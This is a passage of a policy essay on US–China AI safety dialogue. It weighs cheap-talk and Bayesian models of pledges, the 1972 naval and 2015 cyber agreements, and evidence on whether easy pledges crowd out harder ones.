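Sheehan's "AI safety in parallel" treats binding agreements as a bonus. The main purposes of talks, in his view, are to help both countries build safer systems and to show each what precautions the other takes. Without that information, he argues, leaders will assume the other side has abandoned safety to win the race.

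That assumption may be too pessimistic about China. A column in Jewish World Review cites a report by the consultancy Concordia AI, which found that China's monthly output of papers on frontier AI safety rose roughly 60 percent between June 2025 and April 2026. But these papers only show what researchers study, and companies can ignore the research.

Better information can be worth money even if nobody's conduct on safety changes. Suppose American officials think there is a 50 percent chance that Chinese laboratories test for a certain danger. Extra American defences would cost $300 million and would save $500 million if the laboratories don't test, but nothing if they do. The expected saving is $250 million, less than the cost, so the officials would not buy them. If the officials learned the truth through talks, they would buy the defences only when needed, gaining $200 million half the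 time. The talks would be worth $100 million on average.

Talks may not reveal the truth, however. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel studied cheap talk, meaning messages that the sender loses nothing by sending and the listener cannot check. In a version of their best-known example adapted to AI, Chinese officials know how thoroughly their laboratories test, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the Americans consider every value equally likely. The Americans want an accurate estimate, but the Chinese officials want that estimate to be 0.1 too high.

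The Americans could not believe an exact figure, because the officials would inflate it. They could learn at most whether the true figure is above or below 0.3. They would estimate 0.65 if told "above" and 0.15 if told "below". An official whose true figure is 0.3 would like them to believe 0.4, which is equally far from both estimates, so he has no reason to prefer either message. Officials with higher figures prefer "above" and those with lower figures prefer "below", so both tell the truth. If the officials wanted to inflate the estimate by 0.25 or more, the Americans could learn nothing. Rivals can thus learn something vague from cheap talk if their interests overlap enough.

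If Chinese officials say they take a risk "very seriously" and test for it, Sheehan does not want the Americans to take their word for it. He thinks a long conversation often shows whether the other side has thought hard about a risk and worked on safeguards. Talks would therefore build confidence in the other side's understanding of the technology, not in its intentions.

Technical understanding is harder to fake than good intentions, so detailed answers about testing are better evidence than a general assurance. Any diplomat can claim that a laboratory tests its models, but only someone who knows the work can explain how the testers overcame a model's refusals and what went wrong. Even detailed answers show only that a country can test its models, and its leaders may still decide not to. Sheehan accepts this and would combine what the Americans learn in talks with a sober analysis of China's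 interests.

Sheehan also expects the Americans to learn something useful for their own rules. In China, experts from companies, universities and government write the technical standards that go with mandatory registration and testing. He thinks much of this system conflicts with American values on free speech and limits on state power, but the United States could borrow some of its technical tools.

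Some supporters of talks value them as a source of intelligence. In July, Jeannette Chu, a former export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing, argued that talking gives the United States "visibility into where China is going" (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). She warned that a country that shut itself out could not understand China's vulnerabilities, let alone exploit them. This argument may persuade American hawks to support the talks, but it also gives Beijing a reason to send delegates who say little. Americans who distrust the talks can object that Chinese delegates will be studying American laboratories too.

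Other sceptics fear that a government could use talks to earn a reputation for responsibility, by describing its safety work, while it goes on racing. This would do the United States little harm if it kept up its own defences and continued to monitor what Chinese companies released, but more if officials treated attendance at meetings as proof of restraint.

### Contacts, definitions and lock-in

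A pledge gives officials a reason to meet regularly, which matters more as other contacts disappear. Xiao reports that Chinese and American researchers have fewer and fewer chances to interact directly. She wants meetings online or in third countries, where they could disagree openly without worrying that taking part would make future travel harder.

Regular meetings could also produce shared definitions. In May 2026, Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy recommended a dialogue on terminology, among other narrow steps. Suppose the two governments agreed that a developer has "lost control" of an agent once the agent runs on a machine the developer did not authorise. The definition would still be useful if China later hid such an incident, because American officials could show other governments exactly which promise China had broken.

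A promise to a foreign government may also bind people at home. A president who wants to abolish a testing rule might hesitate if that would also break a promise to China. Recent experience suggests that this constraint is weak. On his first day back in office in January 2025, Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI, and the Geneva talks lapsed under him. The principle of human control over nuclear weapons has fared better, but no president has had much reason to abandon it. A promise may bind companies more effectively than presidents, provided that the government turns it into law.

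A joint pledge could also become a standard for other countries. Bessent has said the United States would put its own "best practices" and values into AI models and then "roll those out to the world". Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) interprets this as an attempt to shape global norms, so Chinese officials may resist a joint standard that looks American. The two countries also back competing institutions. China has launched a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, which some in Washington see as a response to Pax Silica, the American-led group on AI supply chains. The international network of AI safety institutes was founded in November 2024 without China. Other countries are most likely to copy a US–China pledge if it covers something few governments dispute, such as the danger of biological weapons.

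### What a kept promise proves

Governments often hope that keeping small promises will build enough trust for larger ones. In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997), James Fearon distinguished two ways a state can make a message believable. It can "sink costs" by accepting a loss now, as when it mobilises troops, or "tie its hands" by arranging to be worse off later if it backs down. Andrew Kydd applied similar reasoning to reassurance in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005), arguing that a reassuring gesture should be risky enough that an untrustworthy state would hesitate to make it, but not so risky that a trustworthy one would refuse.

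Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, shows how much difference the cost makes. Suppose the United States initially sees a 0.5 probability that China is reliable, meaning that it tries to keep its word even when this is costly. A reliable rival keeps a cheap pledge with a probability of 0.95, and an unreliable one does so with a probability of 0.90, because it gains little by cheating. If China keeps the pledge, the probability that it is reliable becomes

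**(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.90) ≈ 0.51**

If keeping the pledge requires a sacrifice, an unreliable rival is much more tempted to cheat and keeps it with a probability of only 0.30. These figures are illustrative.

| What China does | Probability if reliable | Probability if unreliable | Revised probability that China is reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps a cheap pledge | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.51 |
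| Keeps a costly pledge | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.76 |
| Breaks a cheap pledge | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.33 |
| Breaks a costly pledge | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.07 |

China would have to keep 22 easy pledges to provide as much evidence of its character as keeping one that requires sacrifice, even if each were a separate test. The United States would learn more from a broken easy pledge, which lowers its estimate by 17 percentage points, than from a kept one, which raises it by about one. But a breach has only a 7.5 percent probability in this example, and it may have an innocent explanation, such as an official who was afraid to answer a hotline without orders.

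These calculations assume that the United States always knows whether China has kept its word. If the United States detects only half of all breaches, seeing no breach of the costly pledge raises the probability that China is reliable to 0.60 instead of 0.76, because China may have cheated without being caught. Breaches of many AI pledges, including promises to test models, can also go undetected.

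If a rival keeps the pledges that a state can most safely keep alone, that is poor evidence that it would also keep a compute cap. China might answer every call on the incident channel and still cheat on a cap that cost it billions of dollars.

### Chips as a test of sincerity

Sheehan opposes loosening US export controls on chips in exchange for Chinese safety measures. He thinks making AI safe requires a sustained desire to solve the problem, and that a country acting only to win a concession will do the work half-heartedly. If Chinese officials want only a concession, he thinks the Americans should walk away. Brookings agrees that chips should stay out of the talks, and adds that the talks should not become a way to limit Chinese AI.

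Sheehan's case is stronger when we consider whether a deal would change what China does. If China would test its models anyway, the United States would be trading chips for testing that would have happened without a deal. If China would not, it would have a reason to do as little testing as possible once it had the chips, and American officials would struggle to detect this.

Fudan University takes a different view, calling chips the "most practically consequential and readily verifiable test" of both sides' sincerity. Signalling theory partly supports this, because chip sales are easier to observe than safety tests and the United States takes a real risk by allowing them. But the sales would mostly show that Washington was willing to trade, and would be little evidence of how carefully either country builds AI.

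The sale of Nvidia's H200 chips to China shows how easily a concession can backfire. Around the time of Trump's visit to Beijing in May, Washington reportedly approved sales of up to 75,000 chips each to about ten Chinese companies. Nvidia had delivered none when Fudan University published its analysis later that month. The US government wanted a share of the revenue and required the chips to pass through the United States for testing, which made China worry about tampering and backdoors. Beijing saw the approvals, which Washington could regard as generous, as a way for the US to profit from China's AI industry and spy on it.

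Chinese officials also suspect that "safety" is another name for holding their country back. Brookings' account of Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, could support that suspicion, since he wants safety agreements that would probably put some constraints on China's AI development and modest ones on America's. Xiao wants both governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a round of talks, which is a smaller request than access to chips. Washington would only have to delay its measures briefly, yet the Commerce Department announced its latest chip measures three days before the Shenzhen meeting. Xiao also criticises Beijing for not setting out a clear public agenda for the dialogue.

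The rivalry limits what either side can offer. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News (*Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?*, 2026) that the United States and China both want to avoid a catastrophe, but they value AI so much for competition that "aggressive action together" is very difficult.

### The naval agreement of 1972

During the 1960s, American and Soviet ships and aircraft often harassed each other at sea. In May 1967, Soviet destroyers collided with the American destroyer USS *Walker* on two successive days. A year later, a Soviet bomber crashed after making several close passes of an American aircraft carrier, killing its whole crew. The United States proposed talks in April 1968. The Soviet Union accepted in November 1970, and the two countries signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement on 25 May 1972.

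The American–Soviet incidents at sea agreement required captains to keep clear of each other, use agreed signals and stop simulating attacks. It did not limit the size or weapons of either navy, as the Federation of American Scientists notes. *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* (Pedrozo, 2012) reports that incidents fell from 100 a year to 40 within two years. During the Arab–Israeli war of 1973, nearly 150 American and Soviet warships deployed to the eastern Mediterranean without a serious incident between them.

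Both navies had an interest in avoiding collisions throughout the 1960s, but it did not stop the harassment, so that interest alone does not explain why they later calmed down. A critic could still point to relations between the two countries, which were improving in the early 1970s. New international collision rules cannot explain the early fall in incidents, because they took effect only in 1977.

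Complaints that led to specific changes are better evidence than the annual totals. In 1983 the US navy secretary, John Lehman, said that when the Americans raised a pattern of Soviet harassment at the annual review, "those practices stopped". According to Winkler's *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (2022), the Americans in turn changed how their aircraft approached Soviet bombers. Later in 1983, after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, Soviet ships interfered with American and Japanese recovery work. The United States protested under the agreement and the interference ended, according to Winkler's *Trust Began with a Lie* (2016).

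A promise to another country can help leaders control their own people, and this may have been one Soviet motive. The Soviet navy had grown so fast that it was putting officers in their early thirties in command of modern warships. During the negotiations in 1971, a senior Soviet officer told an American delegate that some of these men might lack the maturity and skill to handle their ships safely. He said the navy had invited the Americans partly "to implement some controls". Winkler recounts this in a paper for the Naval History and Heritage Command, but also considers other motives, including the prestige of dealing with the US Navy as an equal.

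The agreement influenced the Americans too. In April 1980, a few months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the US Navy complained of Soviet violations around the USS *Harlan County* and considered postponing the annual review. A legal adviser, M. J. Cifrino, warned that the Soviets might then claim the United States had breached the agreement, and added that the review was the proper place to seek redress. The Americans went to Moscow two weeks later but skipped the more lavish entertainment. This offended their hosts, who kept pointing out that the Soviet navy had not invaded Afghanistan.

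The reviews also worked because the Americans did not treat them as a chance to spy. Before the first one, in 1973, Vice Admiral J. P. Weinel told his delegation to take no interest in Soviet secrets. The airline then lost the Soviet delegation's luggage. When Admiral Vladimir Alekseyev demanded to know where it was, Weinel falsely replied, for reasons he never understood, that the Americans had not finished searching it. Alekseyev told people for the rest of his visit what an honest man Weinel was. People tend to believe an embarrassing admission because a liar has little reason to make one.

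Dangerous encounters continued. In February 1988, two Soviet warships rammed two American ones in the Black Sea while the Americans were challenging Soviet claims to territorial waters. The Naval Historical Foundation's *Incidents at Sea*, a review of Winkler's book, mentions more than 300 reportable incidents with the Soviet, Russian and Chinese navies since 1972. Still, Winkler's dissertation, *Cold War at sea*, found that the navies' own channel changed behaviour more successfully than ordinary diplomacy had. By the mid-1990s, eleven other countries had signed similar agreements with Russia.

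The Soviet record at sea under the naval agreement was poor evidence that Moscow would show restraint elsewhere. Moscow gave up little by avoiding collisions, and it invaded Afghanistan after seven years of doing so fairly well.

Pedrozo opposed a similar agreement with China partly because it would not have covered those responsible for most of the harassment of American ships. Between 2005 and 2009, these were Chinese maritime and fisheries agencies, not the navy. In March 2009, for example, two cargo ships acting on government orders blocked an American surveillance ship. An AI pledge that covered government laboratories but not private companies would leave a similar gap.

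### The cyber-theft agreement of 2015

On 25 September 2015, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" hacking to steal intellectual property for commercial advantage. The agreement did not cover ordinary spying. American officials had accused China of large-scale commercial theft for years, so keeping the promise could have required China to give up much more than answering a hotline would.

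The first results looked excellent. The security company FireEye tracked 72 groups that it believed were based in China or served Chinese interests. In June 2016 it reported that their intrusions had fallen 90 percent in two years, according to Fortune's *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016). It counted 262 intrusions since early 2013, 182 of them on U.S. networks. Dark Reading's *China Still Successfully Hacking US, But Less* gives some of the monthly figures.

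| Month | Intrusions by the groups that FireEye tracked |
|---|---|
| April 2014 | More than 70 |
| July 2015 | 40 |
| May 2016 | Fewer than 5 |

The timing makes it hard to credit the agreement with the whole decline. Intrusions had already fallen by about 30 a month before July 2015, and FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016) describes another drop just before Xi's visit that September, possibly meant to avoid bad publicity. Lawfare concluded that most of the decline came before the agreement. FireEye attributed the change to Xi's reorganisation of the military, public exposure of Chinese hacking and growing American pressure. The United States had charged five Chinese officers with commercial spying in May 2014, shortly before the decline began, and newspapers reported in September 2015 that Washington was preparing sanctions.

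The agreement may still have added something. China may have started changing its conduct during the dispute because it expected to have to promise something. If so, comparing the figures before and after the signing would understate the effect. The promise also gave China a way to end the dispute without admitting that it had stolen anything. Two months later, the G20 leaders endorsed the same rule, so the agreement had some success as a standard for other countries.

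American officials could not easily tell whether China was complying. FireEye saw 13 hacking groups break into corporate networks between September 2015 and June 2016, including those of semiconductor and aerospace companies, but in several cases it saw no data leave. Galante, a FireEye analyst, explained in Fortune's *China’s Cyber Spying on the U.S. Has Drastically Changed* (2016) that her company could see which networks hackers had entered. To prove commercial theft, someone would also have to show that the stolen data had reached a company that used it. The agreement's wording made this harder, since navigation technology, for example, could help either a weapons programme or a business. Council on Foreign Relations' *US China Cyber Espionage Deal One Year Later* adds that Chinese hackers may simply have become stealthier.

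But in December 2018, the US Justice Department charged two Chinese men over a long hacking campaign and accused China of breaking the 2015 promise, which China denied. In the Bayesian example, officials who could detect only half of all breaches would have raised their estimate of China's reliability from 0.5 to no more than 0.60 during the quiet period. Anyone who had treated the 90 percent decline as proof of good faith would have had to lower their estimate much more.

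## Whether easy pledges crowd out harder ones

An easy pledge that changes little could still do harm by making a harder one less likely, an effect researchers call crowding out. Suppose the incident channel and an exchange of testing methods let both governments announce that they had dealt with AI risk, and their officials then stopped thinking about a compute cap. Each easy pledge might be worth keeping on its own, yet the world could end up less safe than if the governments had signed neither.

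Let v be what the easy pledge adds each year, and V what the harder one would add if both sides kept it. If q₀ is the chance of getting the harder pledge without the easy one, and q₁ is the chance with it, signing the easy pledge pays when

**v > (q₀ − q₁)V**

An easy pledge's effect on later agreements can matter more than its direct benefit. The illustrative testing pledge was worth $22.5 million a year if it raised the chance of testing from 50 to 95 percent. Suppose a cap that both sides kept would be worth $10 billion a year. The testing pledge would then do net harm if it lowered the chance of such a cap by more than 0.225 percentage points. If it raised that chance by one point, the gain would be $100 million a year, more than four times the pledge's direct benefit.

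This worry is smaller if the harder pledge has almost no chance anyway. If a cap had a one-in-a-thousand chance, crowding it out would lose at most $10 million of expected value, which is less than the testing pledge adds.

### How an easy pledge could get in the way

Negotiators have limited time. Bessent and He Lifeng handle trade as well as AI, and few officials in either capital understand both frontier models and diplomacy. If they spend a month defining an incident, they cannot discuss training limits during that month. But this matters only if they would otherwise have discussed something harder, so it does not matter if their leaders have already ruled out limits.

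People who hear that Washington and Beijing have opened a line for AI emergencies may also conclude that someone is handling the problem, and press their representatives less.

Opponents of strict rules can use an easy pledge to delay them even if the public is not fooled. A company that dislikes a proposed testing law can point to a voluntary accord and ask legislators to wait and see whether it works, which gives undecided legislators a respectable reason to do nothing.

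Finally, a government can use up its concessions on easy pledges. Suppose Washington is willing to postpone one set of trade restrictions in exchange for Chinese cooperation on AI. If it trades the postponement for a hotline, it has nothing left to offer for a limit on training. This mistake is easy to avoid, because a state that benefits from a hotline whatever its rival does needs no concession to join one.

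Crowding out is not always a loss, because a government might reasonably decide not to pursue a harder measure if an easy one removed most of the danger. *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, an economic model of companies that regulate themselves, found that self-regulation saves administrative costs but also leads to delay. *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* adds that the benefits depend on companies making a genuine effort. A hotline does nothing to make a model safer, so it would not justify dropping a harder measure.

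### How an easy pledge could prepare the way

*On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) gave the classic account of how weak agreements can grow. Some treaties are "umbrella agreements", which build consensus before governments attempt more specific rules. Negotiating even a weak treaty makes a government work out what it wants. Before the 1985 convention on the ozone layer, the US State Department had to clear its draft position with nine other bodies, including the space agency, the trade representative and the Environmental Protection Agency. Chayes and Chayes thought that officials can use this process to discover interests they did not know they had.

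Once a treaty is in place, officials normally follow it out of habit. A bureaucracy doesn't have enough staff to recalculate the costs and benefits of every rule, and anyone who proposes breaking the treaty has to persuade the rest. An American office that had exchanged test messages with Beijing every day for two years would probably find it easier to start exchanging notices of large training runs than one that had never dealt with Beijing.

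Easy pledges could also supply missing facts. At a Brookings event in October 2026, James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, said that arms control was the wrong framework for AI at this stage, citing differences in how the two sides see the risks and a lack of the data that such negotiations need, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). Incident reports and comparisons of test results could reduce both obstacles. A shared text would also help, because amending an existing definition of "loss of control" is usually quicker than writing one during a crisis.

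### Why good compliance proves little

Governments keep most of the international agreements they sign. Chayes and Chayes, members of what other scholars call the managerial school, find this encouraging. They argue that states rarely cheat deliberately and mostly fall short because a treaty is ambiguous, they lack the capacity to carry it out, or circumstances have changed. They therefore favor better information, technical help and ways to settle disputes, and see little need for punishment.

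*Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) uses a story about school orchestras to question what a good compliance record shows. A school board member who wants to cut the music budget attends 15 concerts in her own district, where rehearsals have fallen by 75 percent, and 15 in a district that has made no cuts. Both sets of orchestras make few mistakes, so she concludes that rehearsals are useless. But orchestras that rehearse less may choose easier pieces. States can likewise choose easy treaties, and a good record of keeping those is weak evidence of how they would handle a hard one.

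Downs and colleagues defined an agreement's depth as how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. They modelled two countries with tariffs of 100 percent that promise each other equal cuts. As the cuts deepen, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits of the deal, so preventing it takes longer punishments. A cut of 5 percent survives if each side threatens to suspend cooperation for two periods after a breach. Even if each threatens never to cooperate again, the deepest cut that holds is about 37 percent. These numbers depend on the model's assumptions, but deeper commitments should need longer punishments in any agreement that each side would like to break while the other keeps it.

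Chayes and Chayes anticipated part of this dispute. They wrote that nobody can measure how well states comply in general, and asked how a statistician should weigh Iraq's respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. They treated the tendency to comply as a useful working assumption. That assumption is sensible for studying how to improve an existing treaty, but it does not answer the objection that states choose easy treaties.

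Downs and colleagues allowed that cooperation may begin with agreements that need little enforcement, and they did not argue that shallow agreements prevent deep ones. In one of their cases, a stronger rule did replace a weak one, but only after 24 years. From 1954, governments limited how much oil tankers could discharge at sea, and for more than two decades ships discharged between three and 30 times the legal limit. In 1978 governments switched to requiring separate ballast tanks, which an inspector can see in port. A port could detain a ship without the right certificate, which cost its operator some $20,000 a day, and compliance became almost perfect.

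### What happens when people see an easier option

The best evidence on public reassurance comes from environmental policy. In six experiments published in 2019, behavioural scientists asked people about a carbon tax of $40 a ton and a "nudge", a small change in how choices are presented. The nudge would enrol households in a renewable energy plan unless they opted out. Some participants could either adopt the tax or do nothing. Others could adopt the tax, the nudge, both or neither, so choosing the nudge didn't require giving up the tax.

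| Experiment | Supported the tax without the nudge on offer | Supported it with the nudge on offer | Fall in percentage points | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First test | 70.3% | 55.0% | 15.3 | Yes |
| Repeat | 71.9% | 63.4% | 8.5 | No |
| Repeat, with the tax's costs spelled out | 45.5% | 37.7% | 7.8 | No |
| New sample, costs spelled out | 45.1% | 26% | 19 | Yes |
| New sample, but the nudge concerned pensions | 43.7% | 44.3% | None | No |

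The direct repeat of the first test narrowly missed statistical significance, and the version with the costs spelled out missed it by more. The same wording then produced a 19-point fall in a new sample. Pooling the environmental experiments gave a clear result of about 0.3 standard deviations, so the effect is probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

The pension nudge did not reduce support for the tax, which suggests that people were not simply reluctant to adopt two policies at once. Support fell only when the nudge addressed the same problem as the tax. In the first test, participants also rated that nudge about as effective as the tax, although a tax would cut emissions far more.

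Better information removed the effect. In the last experiment, support for the tax was 70 percent when participants considered it first and 60 percent when they considered the nudge first. Explaining how little the nudge would achieve raised support for the tax to 72 percent, and telling people that the tax revenue could pay for cuts in other taxes raised it to 73 percent. Neither explanation made the nudge less popular.

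Werfel (2017), in *Household behaviour crowds out support for climate change policy*, found a similar pattern in Japan, where the 2011 earthquake and tsunami had led to a national campaign to save electricity. He surveyed more than 14,000 people, according to Scientific American, and those he randomly asked to report their own energy-saving became less likely to support a higher carbon tax. The effect was larger among those who had taken more steps to save energy, and it appeared regardless of political views. Werfel told Stanford News (2017) that once people felt they had done enough, "they said that the government shouldn't make them do more". *Priming for individual energy efficiency action crowds out support* (2022) extended the finding to agriculture by first asking respondents to think about low-cost ways to reduce emissions.

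In *Moderating spillover* (2021), however, Sparkman, Attari and Weber found that drawing attention to people's own green behaviour rarely lowered their support for climate policy and sometimes raised it. Small differences in what a survey asks people to think about may determine whether they feel they have done their share or feel they are the kind of person who cares about the problem.

Voluntary action by companies is a closer parallel to AI pledges. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, tested how voters, environmental activists and government officials responded to voluntary programmes. Fairly modest programmes made all three groups less eager for strict laws. The effect was strongest when every company in an industry took part. An earlier version, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2017), reported the effect only when nearly all companies took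 part. By this logic, an accord that covers every leading AI developer would weaken demand for a law more than an equally weak accord that leaves several out.

Exposing a weak promise may do little to restore public demand for regulation. Kolcava (2022), in *Greenwashing and public demand for government regulation*, tested this on 2,112 Swiss adults. Some read about voluntary efforts by retailers to reduce plastic waste or by car importers to cut emissions. Others read the same text followed by an accusation that the companies were exaggerating. The accusation made people think the efforts were less effective, but it hardly changed how much regulation they wanted.

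### From survey answers to diplomacy

These experiments are better evidence about domestic law than about negotiations between Washington and Beijing. Participants judged policies for a few minutes, and nobody tested whether the effect lasted until a vote. A 15-point fall in support also need not reduce the chance of an agreement by 15 points. A cap with 85 percent support could lose 15 points and remain popular, while one with 51 percent could lose its majority.

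Expertise does not seem to protect people from this effect. One of the carbon-tax experiments involved 641 alumni of a public policy school, over half of whom had held a position influencing policy. Support for the tax was 76 percent when they considered it first and 59 percent when they considered the nudge first. This result and Malhotra and colleagues' findings on government officials suggest that an easy option could distract the people who write negotiating instructions as well as voters.

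People also learn from an international pledge that the other country is acting, which they don't learn from a household nudge. *They reduce, we reduce* surveyed 4,000 people in China, India, Japan and the United States. Those who thought other countries were making a serious effort on climate change were more supportive of climate policy at home. The survey cannot show which view caused the other, since people who care about the climate may also think better of foreign governments. But an American who learns that China tests its models may become more willing to accept American rules, which would offset some of the reassurance.

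Public opinion matters less in China, where leaders do not need votes to approve an agreement. In the United States, a formal treaty needs two-thirds of the Senate, so a small loss of support could defeat it. An informal understanding like September's needs no vote, and few Americans are likely to know what it contains. For the current AI pledges, a complacent public is probably a less serious danger than officials having too little time for harder pledges, or opponents deliberately offering easy pledges in their place. No experiment has measured either of these last two dangers in diplomacy, so history is the main guide.

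### The nuclear test ban and the ozone layer

In the 1950s, nuclear tests in the atmosphere spread radioactive fallout around the world. An American test in 1954 contaminated a Japanese fishing boat and killed one of its crew, and scientists later found radioactive strontium in children's teeth. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began negotiating a ban on all tests in 1958, but they could not agree on how to check for small underground explosions. By early 1963 the United States wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, and the Soviet Union would accept no more than three.

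In the summer of 1963, negotiators dropped underground tests from the proposed ban and finished a treaty in less than two weeks. The Limited Test Ban Treaty, signed that August, banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where other countries could detect them from a distance. In the preamble, the parties promised to seek an end to all tests. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff supported the treaty only on conditions that included a vigorous programme of underground testing. The Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19.

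The United States and the Soviet Union each conducted about twice as many nuclear tests after the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty as before it, and nearly all of the later tests were underground. A comprehensive ban did not open for signature until 1996. The US Senate rejected it in 1999, and it has not entered into force.

The partial test ban shows three of the ways an easy measure could get in the way of a harder one. Fallout declined, and with it the public anger that had pushed governments to negotiate. Supporters of testing used the partial ban to argue for more of the testing it allowed. President Kennedy also used up political influence winning the military's support for a partial measure. Even so, the treaty may have done little to hurt the chances of a comprehensive ban, because the dispute over inspections had already blocked one for years. It also spared millions of people further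 exposure to fallout.

Negotiations to protect the ozone layer went differently. By the early 1980s scientists suspected that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans, were destroying the layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. Governments met in Vienna in March 1985 but could not agree on limits for CFCs. Their convention committed them only to research, monitoring and exchanging information. They also passed a resolution calling for more talks on CFCs and a conference to adopt a protocol, if possible in 1987.

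Two months later, British scientists reported a large seasonal hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. In September 1987, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required industrial countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. In 1990 they agreed to eliminate those CFCs by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the deadline up to 1996.

| | Limited Test Ban Treaty | Vienna Convention |
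|---|---|---|
| What governments gave up | Tests outside the ground | Nothing beyond the cost of research |
| Effect on the harm people could see | Fallout declined | None |
| The next step they named | A general aim of ending all tests | A protocol on CFCs, if possible in 1987 |
| What followed soon afterwards | Public concern faded | The discovery of the ozone hole |
| The harder agreement | 33 years later, and not in force | Two and a half years later |

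The resolution may not explain the difference, because the ozone talks had other advantages. People became frightened of the ozone hole after the weak ozone agreement, but they were already frightened of fallout before the weak agreement on nuclear testing. Chemical companies were also developing substitutes for CFCs, while generals had no substitute for testing a warhead.

Downs and colleagues doubted that Montreal was a deep agreement. They cited economists who thought it mostly recorded reductions that polluters were already prepared to make, and noted that most of the cuts came before ratification. Companies may have started early because they expected a rule, as with Chinese hacking before the 2015 agreement. The complete phase-out of the 1990s is harder to dismiss as shallow. It also fits the argument about enforcement, because the protocol restricted trade in CFCs with countries that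 had not joined.

The comparison suggests that an easy agreement is most likely to crowd out a harder one when it removes the harm that people notice and leaves the rest. An AI hotline is more like the Vienna Convention, since it would not stop any incidents and so gives people little reason to relax. A pledge against helping terrorists build biological weapons is closer to the test ban, because if it worked, it could remove one of the most frightening dangers of AI while states continued to race. This risk doesn't justify rejecting the pledge, but it is a good reason to write the next step into the same text.

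### How ambitious the AI talks should be

In their Brookings article, Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander want the AI dialogue to remain a regular exchange among technical experts, without aiming for a binding treaty "or even shared norms". Red lines and limits on releasing models might come up eventually, but only after the two sides had restored a minimum of trust. They think governments that want to negotiate regulation should do so separately.

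*How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026), published on the same day in July, described where such an exchange might lead. A neutral technical body would set standards for cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control. Authorised auditors would test models against these standards, and websites that host foreign open models would have to check that those models had passed. The first step would be to share information about risks, without expecting agreement at that stage. This is close to the Vienna approach, but sets no date for the second step.

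China Daily reported that Kyle Chan of Brookings would begin with "selective sharing" of limited information about incidents, including some already public. He expects the two sides to build on this gradually. Sheehan also supports technical exchange without binding restraints.

Some analysts want more from the start. Paul Triolo, whom Brookings quotes, thinks the dialogue could become a "crisis management mechanism" in which the two governments define red lines for cyberattacks, biological risks, autonomous military escalation and model theft. MacCarthy and Schonander consider this too ambitious for the next phase. Red lines are harder to agree on than testing methods because a government that crosses one can be accused of doing so, but they would give the incident channel the definitions it lacks.

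Supporters of a halt doubt that there is time for gradual steps. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares called for an international ban, with monitoring of large collections of AI chips. People who expect a catastrophe within a few years welcome an agreement to exchange methods only if it brings a ban closer.

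Much of this disagreement is about speed. The ozone talks are among the most successful examples of gradual cooperation, yet the Montreal Protocol took effect nearly four years after the Vienna meeting. In Gan's model of three racing companies, AI goes from automating software engineering to surpassing human scientists in 18 months. If that is even roughly right, the step-by-step approach that worked for ozone would be too slow for AI, and negotiators would need to discuss limits while still setting up the hotline.

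The other disagreement is about whether a harder agreement is possible now. If it is not, the modest exchange crowds nothing out, and refusing it would leave the two countries with neither. Trump and Xi have not proposed a joint limit on training, and neither country could yet verify one, so the modest exchange is a good choice for now. The case for it would weaken if a serious accident made both leaders willing to accept limits, because officials might then cite the exchange as proof that they were already dealing with the problem.

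### Drafting an easy pledge that leads somewhere

The easiest safeguard is to say plainly how little a pledge does. In the carbon-tax experiments, telling people how little the nudge does restored support for the tax. A joint statement on the incident channel could likewise say that the channel does not limit either country's models or make them safer. Politicians may dislike this because they want to announce a success, but it would not require them to concede anything in the negotiations.

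Negotiators can also set both a subject and a date for the next step. The September texts set a month for another exchange of views but did not specify what officials should have ready by then. A stronger text might require each government to submit a written proposal by June 2027 listing which training runs it would be willing to report to the other. The ozone resolution is the best precedent, though the discovery of the ozone hole makes it impossible to know how much the deadline contributed.

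The nuclear arms talks are a warning against relying on such promises. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a five-year interim agreement on missiles and promised to keep negotiating a fuller one. Downs and colleagues describe the interim agreement as a freeze on land-based launchers at levels the two sides had already reached or planned. The two governments did sign a successor in 1979, but it was also shallow, since it still allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 percent.

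Review clauses have a better record when governments tie them to new evidence. The Montreal Protocol required its members to reassess their controls in 1990 and at least every four years after that, using current scientific and economic information. A large majority could tighten the existing limits for everyone without new ratifications. The test ban also had an amendment procedure, but the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union could each veto any change. When other members held a conference in 1991 to turn the treaty into a comprehensive ban, American and British opposition stopped them.

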